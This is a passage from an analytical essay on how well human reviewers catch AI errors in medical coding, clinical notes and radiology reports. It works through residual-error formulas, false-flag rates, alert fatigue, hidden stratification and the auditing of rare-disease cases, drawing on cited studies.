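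Planted errors also differ from the ones a model makes on its own. A careful reader can catch a laboratory value that conflicts with the rest of the summary, but a model may invent a detail that fits everything around it, which only the original record would expose. Two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues audited wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician had said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note described a rash under the examination heading. The clinician who took the call could spot this at once, but a coder who receives the note later might not know that the consultation took place by telephone.

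Omissions leave nothing on the page to question. They made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compared with their own, but only 23.1% of the errors in the Fox audit.

Fox and colleagues also cite a preprint by Bergman and co-workers on one company's scribe, covering 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while clinicians without its help found them in 6.2%. The preprint treats these results as bounds on the true error rate, so neither establishes which notes contained errors, and the gap does not show that clinicians missed three quarters of the errors. The company's research team produced the evaluation and, according to Fox and colleagues, did not publish the instrument behind the figures.

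The gap could mean that clinicians overlooked errors, that the software raised false alarms, or that the two applied different standards. Different standards alone could easily produce a gap of this size. Fox and colleagues had the same AI model judge 1,295 possible errors twice, changing only its instructions. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any that it could reasonably defend, and 79.0% under more lenient instructions. A strict standard can also exclude real errors. A physician on the team reviewed nine possible errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, without knowing their decisions, and judged all nine genuine. To find out how many errors the clinicians in the preprint missed, independent clinicians would have to judge the notes that only the software flagged, without knowing which notes those were.

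### When does a better model leave more errors?

Even if reviewers catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, fewer errors may remain, because there were fewer to begin with. Suppose that reviewers repair every error they notice and never spoil a right answer, so that r = 1 and o = 0. The formula for residual error then reduces to

e(1 − d)

or the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. In the table, detection falls from 80% to 40% when the hospital replaces its old model.

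| | Model's error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Much better model | 2% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Somewhat better model | 4% | 40% | 2.4% |

The somewhat better model makes less than half as many errors as the old one but leaves more of them in the records. In general, if the old values are e₁ and d₁ and the new ones e₂ and d₂, the new model leaves fewer errors only if

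e₂ / e₁ < (1 − d₁) / (1 − d₂)

For fewer errors to remain after review, the model's error rate has to shrink by a larger factor than the miss rate grows. Here the miss rate triples, from 20% to 60%, so the new model's error rate must be less than a third of the old model's, or below about 3.3%. The old model left 2% of cases wrong after review, so a new model that errs in fewer than 2% of cases would leave fewer errors even if nobody checked its work.

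The rarity of errors alone probably wouldn't cancel out a large improvement in the model. If reviewers missed a model's errors at the rates from the baggage experiment (16% at a prevalence of 10%, and 30% at 1%), cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the errors left after review from 1.6% to 0.3% of outputs. A modest improvement is riskier if it changes how people work, for example if an office decides that the model's outputs now need only a glance.

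The same condition applies separately to each kind of case, so a new model can reduce errors overall while increasing them for a rare diagnosis. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 notes concern rare diseases. The new model is far better on common diseases but only slightly better on rare ones, perhaps because it had few examples of them to learn from. The share of errors that reviewers catch again falls from 80% to 40% for both.

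| | Old model's errors | Left after review | New model's errors | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases (9,900 notes) | 940 | 188 | 150 | 90 |
| Rare diseases (100 notes) | 60 | 12 | 50 | 30 |
| All notes | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 120 |

The share of all notes that are still wrong after review falls from 2% to 1.2%, but among rare-disease notes it rises from 12% to 30%. The reviewer has become less careful because the model does so well on common diseases, and this harms patients with rare diseases.

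This example assumes that reviewers trust the model equally on every kind of note. They could avoid the problem if they knew where the model was weak and stayed careful there. The experiment with three displays suggests that people may not do this on their own, even when the displays are separate objects on a screen. A coder sees common and rare diagnoses in the same list, and with only one rare case in every hundred notes, it could take her months to learn that the model gets half of the rare cases wrong.

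## How long does a check take, and what does a heavy workload do to it?

A coder could protect patients with rare diseases by spending longer on those patients' notes, but hospitals often adopt a model to save time. Some of the saving is harmless, because a coder who picks a code from a list no longer has to type search terms and scroll through a browser. The rest may come from reading less of the note or looking up fewer terms, which shortens the check itself. Measuring only the total time a coder spends on each note doesn't show how much of the saving came from each source.

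### The Easy-ICD trial

Chomutare and colleagues tested Easy-ICD with coders in Norway and Sweden, who each coded ten long Swedish discharge summaries (307 words on average) and then ten short ones (166 words). Fifteen people supplied complete data, which gave 300 codings. Nine had the tool's suggestions only for the short summaries, and the other six had them only for the long ones.

| | Coders alone | Coders with suggestions |
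|---|---|---|
| Long notes: median time | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds |
| Long notes: middle half of times | 174 to 381 seconds | 76.5 to 201 seconds |
| Long notes: correct | 62% | 67% |
| Short notes: median time | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Short notes: middle half of times | 65 to 189.5 seconds | 76 to 169 seconds |
| Short notes: correct | 60% | 70% |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 123 seconds on long notes (95% confidence interval 81 to 164). On short notes, coders were slightly slower with the tool, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy did not change significantly for either length, but this is weak reassurance because the confidence interval for long notes runs from 11 percentage points worse with the tool to almost 20 points better.

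The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the analysis treats ten codings by one person as if ten different people had made them. If differences between coders explained 30% of the variation in time, the 150 codings of long notes would provide about as much information as 40 independent ones.

A bigger problem is that the trial can't separate the effect of length from differences between the two groups. Six of the nine people who coded the long notes without suggestions were Norwegian, while five of the six who coded them with suggestions were Swedish. The notes were in Swedish, which Norwegians can usually read, but perhaps not as quickly as Swedes. If the mostly Norwegian group needed 1.6 times as long for any note, and the tool cut everyone's time by 27% whatever the length, the four medians would be almost exactly the same as those in the trial. The tool probably saved some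 time, but the trial is poor evidence that it saves more on long notes.

We could learn little about rare cases from an effect of length, even if it is real, because the notes that Chomutare and colleagues call "complex" in an earlier version of the paper were only longer. Few of the 20 test notes probably needed an uncommon code, since the researchers drew them at random and about 80% of the tool's training data used only about 20% of its 415 digestive-disease codes.

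The coders may have saved time by checking less. An average long note takes 77 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed. The median of 121.5 seconds leaves some time to compare codes, but a quarter of the codings with suggestions took 76.5 seconds or less, so some coders probably skimmed. An experienced coder may know where in a summary to find the main diagnosis, and skimming may do no harm when the suggestion is right. The software logged whether coders accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, but Chomutare and colleagues did not analyse what happened when the suggestions were wrong.

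### Ten minutes to two, and nine minutes to eight

The largest reported saving comes from a mapping tool built by Kakao Healthcare, a South Korean company. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, report that the average time to map a hospital's term to SNOMED CT fell from 10 minutes to 2.4. The figures come from a six-person team's logs over six months. In the Seoul experiment, the recorded time for each short text fell by a little over half.

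Much of the Kakao time saving probably came from work other than checking. The tool looks for terms with the same wording as a SNOMED CT description or an earlier confirmed mapping, and it applies each validated mapping to every duplicate of the term. People had to map 70% of terms by hand, down from 100%. If the 2.4-minute average includes the other 30%, and those took almost no time, the terms mapped by hand took about 3.4 minutes each.

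The team also expanded abbreviations by hand, one of the slowest steps, because "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis in neurology and mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, in cardiology. Park and colleagues describe this step as part of preparing the data, so the 2.4 minutes may not include it. A hospital whose notes are full of unexplained abbreviations could therefore save less time.

Park and colleagues did measure some kinds of quality. When the team created new concepts, the share of duplicates fell from 0.8% to 0.1%, and violations of SNOMED CT's modelling rules fell from 264 to 75. Software can detect both faults, but neither measure would reveal a well-formed mapping with the wrong meaning, which is the error a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss. The time to resolve an error during review also fell, from 8 minutes to 2, but that applies only to errors someone had already found.

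*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller time saving, and clearer signs that the model had influenced the reviewers. It studied ten therapists who audit notes for Headway, a US network of mental-health providers. The auditors pass or fail each note on 13 items, such as whether the clinician asked about suicidal thoughts. From August 2025, they also saw a language model's verdict and reasons for each item. Average time per note fell from 8.77 minutes to 8.06, a saving of 43 seconds, or about three seconds per item.

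The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but changes on individual items ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 35%. The large changes came on items where auditors agreed with the model more than 90% of the time, while pass rates on items with less agreement hardly moved. For example, auditors became much less likely to pass treatment plans as evidence-based, and more likely to pass the recording of a patient's history of trauma or self-harm.

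This looks like movement towards the model's ratings, and it may have been an improvement. A history of trauma can appear in several parts of a note, so a model that finds the passage saves the auditor a search and may prevent an unfair fail. Or the auditors may have stopped judging these items for themselves. McLeod and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent set of correct ratings. They also compared one period with a later one, and the ten auditors might have become 43 seconds faster anyway with another few months of practice.

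### When a correction takes extra work

Correcting a suggestion usually takes longer than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference changes what people accept. They recruited 2,784 US residents online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Each person saw ten tables and said whether the figure suggested for each was correct.

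Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things:

- whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the right one or only mark it as wrong;
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong;
- whether people could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

They then measured performance on the other seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

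People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, whether the suggestions were wrong or right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work therefore seems to have made people less willing to reject suggestions, rather than worse at the task. If a similar shift happened in an office where the model is right 98% of the time, the percentage of correct decisions could rise even though people accepted more of the model's errors.

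In Beck and colleagues' experiment, correcting a wrong figure took little extra work, because participants could often replace it with another from the same table. A coder who rejects a code for "NIPD" may have to search a terminology with hundreds of thousands of concepts, and she may not know what to search for. If a little typing discourages corrections, a search like that should discourage them more, especially for unfamiliar terms. This is a prediction, because the experiment did not vary the amount of work.

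The bonus had no consistent effect. It may have been too small, or people may have doubted that they could reach the top 10%. They may also have already been trying their best and lacked the knowledge to do better. The first three figures made no meaningful difference to later answers either, so three early successes or failures apparently weren't enough to change how people checked.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more wrong figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

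People spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). They corrected 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, which suggests they were checking. Comparing a number with a table takes about as long whether or not the two match, so a proper check could produce equal times.

People most often missed errors that depended on a rule, and caught only 31% of the figures that were wrong under the task's definitions. In one table, a correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. This is the experiment's closest test of an unfamiliar term, but the people who struggled with it were online workers with no training in emissions accounting, not professional reviewers.

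In the study by Beck and colleagues, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their answer was right or wrong, and their total time was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy. When the researchers adjusted for attitudes and other characteristics, slower people missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. A manager who enforced a minimum time per item would therefore catch people who click through without looking, but not those who look carefully and don't understand what they see.

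### How an average time target squeezes the slow cases

Unfamiliar terms take longer to check, so a target for average time affects them most. Suppose a reviewer has 600 items a day. Most take half a minute, but 30 contain a term she has to look up and take six minutes each.

| | Items | Minutes each | Total minutes | Total under a 300-minute budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 570 | 0.5 | 285 | 285 |
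| Unfamiliar | 30 | 6 | 180 | 15 |
| All | 600 | 0.775 | 465 | 300 |

The unfamiliar items make up 5% of the work but take 39% of the time. If her employer then allows 300 minutes for the same 600 items, the familiar ones take 285 of those minutes, which leaves half a minute for each unfamiliar one. The abbreviation studies found that deciphering a single acronym can take more than 80 seconds. The target of 30 seconds per item may still seem reasonable, because a typical item takes that long.

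In general, if a share u of the items is unfamiliar, familiar items take f minutes each and the average has to be T, the time left for each unfamiliar item is

[T − (1 − u)·f] / u

If familiar items still take the same time, each second the employer cuts from the average check therefore takes 1/u seconds off each unfamiliar item. That is 20 seconds when unfamiliar items are 5% of the total (u = 0.05), and more when they are rarer.

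A reviewer could instead cut the time for every item by the same proportion, to about 19 seconds for a familiar item and just under four minutes for an unfamiliar one. But familiar items still take some minimum time to read and click through, while a search is easy to abandon. A reviewer who is behind can save nearly six minutes by accepting one unfamiliar suggestion without searching, and would have to rush about 30 familiar items to save as much. Letting the model accept easy items by itself could free some time, provided its confidence scores can identify them.

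Real review times have long tails. In the Headway audit, the standard deviation before the model arrived was 9.64 minutes, larger than the average of 8.77 minutes. Because times can't be negative, this means some reviews took far longer than most. After the model arrived, the average fell but the standard deviation rose slightly, to 10.28 minutes, so there is no sign that the auditors responded to the model by cutting their longest reviews short. But interruptions can also produce very long times, and McLeod and colleagues did not report whether the slow notes contained anything unusual. They also describe routine monitoring of volume and timeliness, not a new, tighter target.

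The example assumes that spending an extra five and a half minutes on an unfamiliar term leads to a better answer. It often should if the reviewer uses the time to look up the term, but Beck and colleagues' results on rule-based errors suggest that extra time helps only reviewers who can find out what they need to know.

### Why most flags are false

A second piece of software could save reviewers time by flagging outputs that look wrong. When errors are rare, though, most of its flags will be false, even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose it flags 90% of the errors (its sensitivity, in the medical sense) and correctly passes 90% of everything else (its specificity). If 1% of reports contain an error, then in 1,000 reports:

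- 10 contain an error, and the software flags 9 of them;
- 990 contain none, and the software flags 99 of those.

Only 9 of the 108 flags are right, or about 8%. For a share of errors p, a sensitivity s and a specificity q, the share of flags that are right is

p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Greater sensitivity would hardly help here, because even if the software caught every error, only 9% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the software in the example would need a specificity of about 99.1%. The formula also shows why tests with many planted errors can mislead a buyer. If half the test reports contained an error, 90% of the flags from the software in the example would be correct.

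In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied brain aneurysms) tried to reduce false flags in radiology reports. They used 1,000 real reports that the source database did not list as erroneous, and planted no errors in them. In the simplest version of their system, a language model found and verified errors in one step. The second version first removed material such as headers and technical notes. In the third, the model also re-examined each suspected error in a separate step. Physicians then judged every flag.

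| Version | Real errors found | False flags | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| With irrelevant text removed | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| With a separate verification step | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The last version cut the number of reports people had to review from about 190 to 88 and found every error the other two had found. Five in six of its flags were still false, because few reports contained errors and its specificity was roughly 92%, close to the figure in the example. The physicians read only the flagged reports, so the number of errors all three versions missed is unknown.

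Reviewing time may have fallen less than the number of flags did. Kim and colleagues assumed 30, 60 or 120 seconds per flag rather than measuring the time. The false flags that disappeared included some that anyone could dismiss at a glance, such as one raised because a report mentioned two different comparison dates. In a sample of 30 false flags from the last version, 16 were for wording that meant the same thing clinically, and 13 were for a contradiction that the text didn't support. A reviewer needs medical knowledge to reject either kind.

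If the remaining flags each took more than twice as long to check, there would be no saving. That seems unlikely, because these two kinds already made up 23 of 30 false flags in the simplest version. At one minute per flag, the reviewers would spend about 16 minutes per real error found with the simplest version and about 6 with the last.

Flags also change what a reviewer expects. Someone who reads only flagged reports sees far more errors per report than someone who reads them all, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But she also learns that most flags are wrong, and may dismiss a correct one that she doesn't understand. If she dismissed three in ten of the correct flags in the earlier example, she and the software together would catch 63% of errors instead of 90%.

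### Overridden alerts and crowded screens

Hospitals have years of experience with false flags, mainly from software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the hospital system, with a median of 87%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two academic medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

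Overriding an alert can be the right decision, for example when the alert repeats an earlier one or the doctor has a good reason for the prescription. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore warns against equating overrides with unsafe care or with alert fatigue, which people often blame for them. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after seeing too many.

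The review of drug-safety software mentions a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later assessment classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. A high override rate there doesn't show whether doctors were making mistakes, because a doctor who overrode 44 of the 48 alerts could have overridden only insignificant ones or could have included all four that mattered. The centre eventually withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

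Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to find out whether alert fatigue consists of cognitive overload, in which people have too much information to sort through in the time available, or desensitisation, in which they respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been receiving it. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering more than 1.2 million reminders about matters such as vaccinations and 326,000 drug alerts.

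The results fit overload better than desensitisation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not show the steady decline over time that desensitisation would predict.

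If extra reminders caused the drop, adding one could reduce the total number a clinician accepts. Suppose she gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth, she would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit.

But low acceptance may partly explain why some clinicians get more reminders and more repeats, since a reminder they ignore can return at the patient's next visit. Clinicians with many reminders per visit may also have sicker patients and more urgent things to do. And clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, whereas simple overload would have led them to accept fewer. Clinicians accepted under 1% of drug alerts, too few to learn much from the study about what lowered that rate.

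Ancker and colleagues found no effect of the amount of work, which they measured by the number of patients and visits per year. This doesn't show that time pressure is harmless, because a clinician with twice as many visits may work twice as many days, and the researchers didn't measure how rushed she was. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a closer measure of time pressure, the number of alerts per shift, in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and had higher override rates, than those who received fewer than 10. But the nurses rated their own vigilance, and wards with more alerts probably differ in other ways.

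These findings suggest that the number of doubtful items on one screen matters to a coder, as well as the number of notes she has that day. The effect may differ in size for a list of twenty candidate codes, because the codes are not alarms and she expects to reject most of them. A screen that marked every low-confidence code in red would be more like the crowded reminders, especially if it kept marking codes she had already checked.

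The effect of a long day is harder to judge. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, but this may reflect practice or the tables themselves, since everyone saw the same three first. Ten tables took about nine minutes, which is too short to show much fatigue. Easy-ICD's coders worked for 40 to 60 minutes but always did the long notes first, so the effects of tiredness and note length can't be separated. Within half an hour, people watching a simulated aircraft system became worse at noticing a failure, at least on the simple task, but a coder reading notes has more to do. None of these studies measured whether a coder catches fewer wrong codes in the seventh hour of work than in the first.

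## Why do averages and audits hide errors in small groups, and what harm follows?

To check whether its review works, a hospital will probably divide the number of records still wrong afterwards by the total. Rare cases are too few to affect this average much. Applying the residual-error formula to common and rare cases separately shows how much the average hides.

Suppose a coding office handles 10,000 notes, and 2% of them are about rare diseases. Its reviewers fix every error they notice (r = 1) and never change a correct suggestion to a wrong one (o = 0). All the rates in this example are invented.

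| | Notes | Model's error rate | Detection rate | Errors left | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 9,800 | 2% | 80% | 39 | 0.4% |
| Rare diseases | 200 | 25% | 40% | 30 | 15% |
| All notes | 10,000 | 2.5% | 72% | 69 | 0.7% |

Only 0.7% of all notes end up with a wrong code, but a patient with a rare disease has about a one in seven chance of getting one. Rare diseases make up 2% of the notes but account for 43% of the remaining errors.

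If the reviewers stopped checking rare cases, the average would rise only from 0.7% to 0.9%, which a manager could easily put down to a bad month.

Review also concentrates the errors. Before anyone checked the suggestions, rare diseases accounted for 50 of the 246 errors, or 20%. The reviewers did help these patients, whose error rate fell from 25% to 15%, but they helped everyone else far more. In general, if group g makes up a share w_g of the cases, its share of the remaining errors is

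w_g·e_g(1 − d_g) / Σ w_i·e_i(1 − d_i)

where the sum runs over all groups. If reviewers noticed 80% of the errors in both groups, the share would stay at 20%, so the rise to 43% comes entirely from the lower detection rate on rare cases. The low-prevalence effect and the abbreviation studies are reasons to expect a lower rate, but none of them measured it for coders who check a model's suggestions. An office that sends reviewers only the model's low-confidence cases could widen the gap further, if the model is confidently wrong about rare diseases.

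### What a random audit finds

If an auditor recodes 500 of these notes, drawn at random, about 10 will concern rare diseases. If each of those 10 has a 15% chance of being wrong, there is about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that the auditor will find no errors among them, even though review works worst for this group.

The other outcomes aren't much more informative. On average she would find three or four errors in the whole sample, one or two of them in rare cases, and might not notice that they had anything in common. If she looked at the rare cases separately and found one error in ten, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate would run from under 1% to about 45%.

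There are also many rare diseases. If the 200 notes cover 100 diseases, with two notes each, the sample has a 90% chance of containing no notes about a given disease. A model could get that disease wrong every time without the audit revealing it.

Stratified sampling, in which the auditor draws a set number of cases from each subgroup, solves part of this problem. If she draws 400 common cases and 100 rare ones, she can expect to find about 15 errors among the rare cases and estimate their error rate to within about 7 percentage points. A simple random sample would have to include about 5,000 notes to yield as many rare cases.

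However, this audit takes longer because rare cases take longer to check. At half a minute per common case and six minutes per rare one, as in the earlier workload example, it would take more than 13 hours instead of about 5. The auditor also has to weight the results by the true size of each group. Because she deliberately drew so many difficult cases, about 3.3% of the notes in her sample would be wrong, nearly five times the office's real error rate.

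A harder problem is that the auditor must know which cases are rare before she samples them. If she sorts the notes by their recorded codes, a rare disease recorded under a common code will end up in the common group. Suppose all 30 errors left in the rare cases are rare diseases recorded under common codes. The notes with rare codes would then be the 170 rare cases that the office coded correctly, and she could check every one without finding a mistake. The 30 wrong ones would be among the 9,830 notes with common codes, where she would need luck to find them.

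To avoid this, she needs some other sign that a case may be rare, such as a laboratory result, a visit to a specialist clinic or a drug that doctors prescribe for only one disease. Choosing these signs and searching for them is often more work than drawing the sample.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

The auditor in this example knew to check rare diseases separately, but sometimes nobody has recorded the feature that separates the cases a model handles well from those it handles badly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and later work on medical imaging generally traces the concern to them.

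A worrying example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. The area under its ROC curve was 0.87, close to the published figure for a model of the same design. But a radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test images, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The area under the curve was 0.94 for those with a drain and only 0.77 for those without.

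The model probably relied on the drain as a sign of the disease. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger, and best on patients whose doctors already knew what was wrong. A hospital that saw only the 0.87 could have bought the model to find the disease in untreated patients, where it was weakest.

A model for hip fractures had an even higher overall sensitivity, at 98.1%. Its sensitivity was 91.1% for fractures across the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13% of the fractures but, based on the published figures, more than half of those the model missed.

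Models don't always do worse on small groups, though. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model to find abnormalities in X-rays of limbs, it did very well on images that contained metal hardware (an area under the ROC curve of 0.98), although these were only 11% of the abnormal images. It did much worse on images with degenerative joint disease (0.76), which were 43% of them. The signs of joint disease are subtle, and the training labels marked only 60% of these images as abnormal. The study compared existing groups of images that differed in several ways, so it can't show how much of any gap is due to rarity.

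The radiologist found the drain problem by reading through errors, which works only if there are enough errors to form a pattern and the reader recognises it. Experts could instead list the important subgroups in advance and label them, but they may leave one out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also had software sort the images into clusters. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two might well have spotted the difference. On the limb X-rays, the share of images with hardware was nearly the same across the clusters, so they were little help.

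*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, an older set of guidelines, advises developers to test every relevant subgroup separately and describes such testing as important for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But it also points out that developers need recorded information to identify the subgroups, and that information is often missing, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026). *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that audits based on recorded categories miss failures caused by features of the image itself.

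Unfamiliar terms are hard to audit for the same reason. A hospital database usually records the patient's age and department, but it is unlikely to have a field for whether a record contains an abbreviation the coder didn't know.

A measure for one rare category can still hide errors in a rarer group within it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that counts plasma cells in bone marrow to diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. Plasma cells may make up as little as 1% of the cells, so a model could miss them all and still classify 99% of cells correctly. Measuring the share of plasma cells it finds would expose this failure. But a model could score well on that measure by recognizing typical plasma cells, yet fail on the immature-looking ones that are most common in aggressive disease. The essay raises this as a possibility and doesn't test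 a model for it.

### How models do on rare codes

Recent tests of medical coding show large gaps for models working alone. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, used discharge summaries from a US hospital. A random sample would have contained mostly common codes, so they grouped notes by how often each note's rarest code appeared in the training data and drew 50 from each of three groups. "Rare" meant at most 100 times and "common" more than 1,000.

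The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of proposed codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the system proposes. A perfect score is 1.

| System | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the hospital's records | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| CodeSeeker, a fixed series of steps run by the language model Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
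| Claude Opus 4.6, free to choose its own look-ups | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |

CodeSeeker nearly closed the gap between rare and common codes, but it did poorly on injuries. For these, coders have to combine several codes under official rules, including codes for how and where the injury happened. On a separate set of injury notes, CodeSeeker scored 0.010 to 0.027 for these codes, depending on their rarity, while the classifier scored 0.256 to 0.435.

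A hospital that replaced the classifier with CodeSeeker would therefore have fewer errors on rare diseases and far more on injuries. An average over all codes would not show either change. The hospital's reviewers, who had learned where the old system went wrong, might keep checking the rare diseases and trust the injury codes.

These scores measure how well systems reproduce the codes the hospital's coders assigned, and some of those codes are wrong. Yock and colleagues mention conditions that coders recorded even though they weren't in the note. They also say newer versions of the models may perform differently. Because they defined rarity by the classifier's training data, the groups may not match what is rare or unfamiliar to a reviewer.

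Looking things up helped these systems, as it helped laypeople decipher abbreviations. Yock and colleagues tested three language models with and without access to official coding references, and access roughly doubled each model's F1 score on rare codes. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.182 to 0.354.

*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), by contrast, reports that its model's errors were concentrated in a few categories, especially codes for a patient's social circumstances, physical environment and difficulties with daily activities. Scores for rare categories varied widely, and the paper attributes the remaining errors in these categories more to unclear documentation than to a lack of examples. That may be right, since a doctor's note can easily be vague about a patient's housing. But if a category is also rare in the test data, its score will vary widely by chance,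 so the variation is weak evidence for either explanation.

### What is left after a person has checked

Fewer studies show which errors remain after a person has worked with the model. *RareLens* (2026) reports the developers' test of a system for diagnosing and managing rare diseases. The test used 371 rare and 916 other cases, with 23 physicians from 10 hospitals, and compared the model alone, physicians alone and physicians using the model.

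At the first stage, where the task was to flag possible rare diseases, overall accuracy was similar in all three conditions (76.4% to 82.9%), but the model flagged 78.4% of the rare cases and unaided physicians flagged only 36.9%. Answering "not rare" every time would have scored 71%, so a physician could miss most rare diseases and still have a respectable average.

The similar averages also imply that the model raised more false alarms. If all 1,287 cases counted equally, it must have flagged at least 15% of the cases that weren't rare, compared with at most 8% for unaided physicians. Part of its advantage therefore probably came from a lower threshold for flagging cases. In a clinic where far fewer than 29% of patients had a rare disease, nearly all its alerts could be false.

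| Rare cases handled correctly | Through the main diagnosis | At every stage, including treatment and prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 52.3% | 21.3% |
| Physicians with the model | 32.4% | 10.0% |
| Physicians alone | 7.0% | 0.8% |

The physicians did much better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone. If they saw the same output, then in at least 42 rare cases the model was correct throughout and the assisted physicians were not. They evidently rejected or ignored some good advice. In the invented example, the coding office never changed a correct suggestion to a wrong one, which now looks optimistic for rare diseases.

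An average gain can also hide cases that got worse. In *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians*, four doctors who weren't eye specialists judged retinal images with and without AI. Their average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 64.7% with AI, but across the four doctors, 189 readings went from right to wrong, about one for every four of the 751 that went from wrong to right. It matters whether those 189 were scattered at random or concentrated in one disease, and the average doesn't show which.

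Reviewers' accuracy with AI assistance also doesn't measure how often they detect the AI's errors. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a randomised trial that counts a physician as right if the final diagnosis appears anywhere in their list of possibilities. This is a sensible measure of whether a model helps, but a physician could score well by adding the model's suggestion to every list without ever noticing when it was wrong.

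No one seems to have made comparable measurements for notes in minority languages. The formula applies to them in the same way. A reviewer who reads the language poorly might have low detection and repair rates, but that is an untested guess.

### Where a wrong code goes next

No published case seems to follow one wrong rare code all the way through a hospital and beyond. There is evidence for individual steps, but the links between them are mostly inference.

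The commercial program that Del-Pinto and colleagues tested misread "RAD" and gave a heart-attack patient a code for reactive airway disease. That isn't a rare diagnosis, but the same kind of error could involve a rare one. The program made this mistake in a study, so any consequences are hypothetical.

The error would probably affect payment first, because codes affect hospitals' income in both Scandinavia and the United States. It is an inference that this particular code would change the bill, but the Norwegian audit of lung-disease records shows that wrong codes can go uncorrected until after the hospital has submitted them.

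The code might also enter a disease registry or a public-health count. Yock and colleagues list epidemiological tracking among the uses of these codes, but the effects of errors described here are calculated rather than observed. If the coding office recorded its 30 misfiled patients under common diseases, a registry built from its codes would miss 15% of the rare-disease patients. Wrongly giving patients a rare-disease code can do more damage. Suppose a disease affects 20 patients in 100,000. If coders gave its code to just 0.02% of everyone else, half the patients in the registry wouldn't have the disease.

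Drug-safety monitoring is vulnerable because it can depend on a few cases. Suppose analysts investigate a drug after three reports of a rare liver injury, and four patients have had the injury. If each patient's code has an independent 15% chance of being wrong, there is an 11% chance that at least two cases are missed and nobody investigates. But a model may misread the same term the same way every time, and if reviewers accept the mistake each time, all four cases are missed. This example is also hypothetical, though Lau and colleagues built their list of codes to record this kind of harm.

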